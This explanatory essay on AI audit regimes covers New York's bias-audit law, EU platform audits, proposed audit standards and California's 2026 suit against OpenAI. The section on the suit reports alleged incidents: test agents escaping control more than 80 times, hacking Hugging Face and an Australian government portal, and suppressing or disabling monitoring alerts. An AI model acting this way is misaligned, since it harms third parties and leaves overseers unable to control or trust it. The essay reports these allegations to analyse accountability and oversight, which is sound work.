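Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain software to screen candidates unless the software has had an independent bias audit in the past year and they have published a summary of it. The auditor divides the selection rate for each sex and ethnic group by the rate for the group selected most often. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

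In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to job applicants from 13.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, which covers only software that replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. Each employer decides whether its software does, so outsiders can't tell an employer that has no such software from one that ignored the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which may be because the software was fair or because employers with worse results decided that the law didn't apply to them.

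In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the New York City department in charge of enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

A mandate for AI audits therefore needs criteria that let outsiders tell whether it applies. SB 53's revenue threshold does this fairly well, since the largest developers clearly exceed $500 million. A law that applied only to "AI that materially influences important decisions" would probably repeat New York's problem.

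Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The rule covers services that the European Commission has named as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company must give its auditor access to the relevant data and premises. The auditor can't have sold the company related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and can't do these audits for the same company for more than ten years in a row.

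The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Under the Commission's detailed rules, failing a single obligation makes the overall opinion negative. If the opinion isn't positive, the platform has a month to respond to the recommendations. It must later publish the audit report and its response, though it can remove confidential information. The first reports came out in late 2024.

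Platforms still choose and pay their auditors, and the audit criteria are also a problem. The Act requires platforms to reduce serious risks, such as those to elections or children, through "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, but doesn't say how much reduction is enough. The detailed rules require each platform to give its auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor who adopts those benchmarks without questioning them is in much the same position as one who accepts the 12 rules of the example log.

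However, the Commission can also investigate platforms itself. It can demand documents, inspect premises and fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million after its own investigation, partly because X's blue ticks misled users about which accounts were verified. Neither SB 53 nor the accord combines routine private audits with a regulator that can investigate for itself. SB 53 has only the regulator, and the accord doesn't have one.

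### California's suit against OpenAI

A company can be sued over a voluntary safety promise. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The case is pending, and no court has ruled on the allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

The state makes two claims under general laws that long predate advanced AI. It claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of testing unsafely.

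The July attack on Hugging Face is central to the case. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. The state also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

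The suit relies partly on what OpenAI told the public. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI gave assurances of strong safeguards while flouting its own policies. The state also alleges that, during experiments and training, the company deliberately leaves out or removes protections that its public models have. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* adds the allegation that OpenAI assured the public that it tested under strict controls and with constant oversight.

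An auditor would recognise these as questions of adherence. To show that the assurances were deceptive, the state can compare a statement such as "constant oversight" with records of who was watching the agents and when. It doesn't have to prove that OpenAI's framework was bad. If the state wins on this point, other companies will have a reason to check their safety claims before publishing them, though some may just publish vaguer claims.

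California's complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. The figure counts cases that OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state points to a case in June in which an agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

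An auditor would need a definition of "lost control" and a list of the incidents, with the severity of each. The true number could also be higher, because a count that depends on the monitoring system could miss incidents in which an agent disabled monitoring. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint also cites OpenAI's own report in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

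The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told investigators. The state says that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and that it has discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

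OpenAI has publicly responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified. It says that since July it has published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards, and set up a framework for finding and disclosing more cases of misalignment. Anthropic and Meta have reported that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, so OpenAI may have a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue. But that complaint doesn't answer the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own safeguards. If the independent report is the investigation by METR and Redwood staff, it covered one attack and can't show what happened in the other incidents.

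California wants the court to forbid the alleged practices, make OpenAI return money and give up profits it gained from them, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, but a court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people a statement misled. The court's orders would probably matter more than the penalty. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could require better monitoring of agents and other safeguards.

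Ho also said that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. If OpenAI refuses a request, an embedded assessor can only report the refusal, whereas a judge can order the company to comply and lawyers can question its staff under oath. But discovery is slow, it comes after the harm, and much of the evidence may stay secret if the parties settle before trial. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating the industry, and 15 other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its Hugging Face records.

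### What a usable standard still lacks

If a legislator wanted to require independent audits of claims like the one about the example log, existing standards would cover part of the work. For example, the IAASB's rules already describe how to plan an engagement and word a conclusion. But five things are missing from the existing standards.

The most basic gap is that no recognised body has defined what counts as a justified answer from an AI model. A single definition for medicine, law and cookery would probably be too vague to use. It seems more promising to have specialists write the criteria for their own field, such as emergency doctors for emergency advice, and to have a general standard govern the process. That standard could require the criteria to be written by someone other than the publisher, include worked examples, and state what happens when graders disagree.

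AI auditors also have no shared standard of materiality, meaning how serious an error must be to affect the audit's conclusion. In financial audits, an error is material if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who use the accounts, and auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit. A numerical threshold doesn't work as well for AI. Suppose an auditor reads the whole example log and finds 60 answers that break a rule about politeness, and one that tells a man with chest pain to lie down and wait. That is 61 failures in 10,000, within the team's 1% limit, but the last one matters more than the other 60 together. Similarly, an approval that came an hour late and a skipped safety test each count as one breach of a safety framework, though the skipped test is more serious. The EU's rules for platform audits include a materiality threshold but leave the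 auditor to set it. A standard for AI could list failures that are material even if they happen only once.

A standard should also set a minimum level of evidence. Brundage and colleagues' Assurance Levels are one proposal, but no law in the table above has adopted them, so a firm that reads a few policy documents can still call its report an audit. For a claim about outputs, a reasonable minimum might be an outside check that the log is complete, a random sample that the auditor chose, and graders who didn't see the team's verdicts. An auditor who couldn't get all of these could not give a positive conclusion, however good the available answers looked.

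Someone also has to decide which auditors are qualified. ISO/IEC 42006 applies only to certifiers of management systems, and enrolment on a register like the one in AB 1405 doesn't show that an auditor can tell a good medical answer from a bad one. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared nine audit regimes, mostly American, in areas such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and financial reporting. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe or uncertain, claims were expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies judge the evidence and audit the auditors.

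For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Under public oversight, private firms could audit governance and security and run black-box tests. Large jurisdictions such as the EU or US might need hundreds of staff for this. They call their capacity estimates rough, and they studied how audit regimes divide the work but not which regimes work best. Still, a government that can't repeat any of the tests would struggle to notice if an auditor it accredited was incompetent.

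It is unclear who pays when an AI audit is wrong. In the United States, accountants are liable to investors who buy shares in a public offering if the audited figures were materially false, unless the accountants can show that they investigated reasonably. Someone who follows bad advice from an "independently audited" AI assistant usually has no contract with the auditor and may have no claim against it. Unlimited liability might lead auditors to refuse the riskiest clients or qualify their conclusions so heavily that nobody could use them. Capping liability at a multiple of the audit fee would be a compromise. The question is more urgent under proposals like SB 813, which would also give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. A person harmed because of a mistaken certificate would bear the whole loss if neither the developer nor the auditor were liable.
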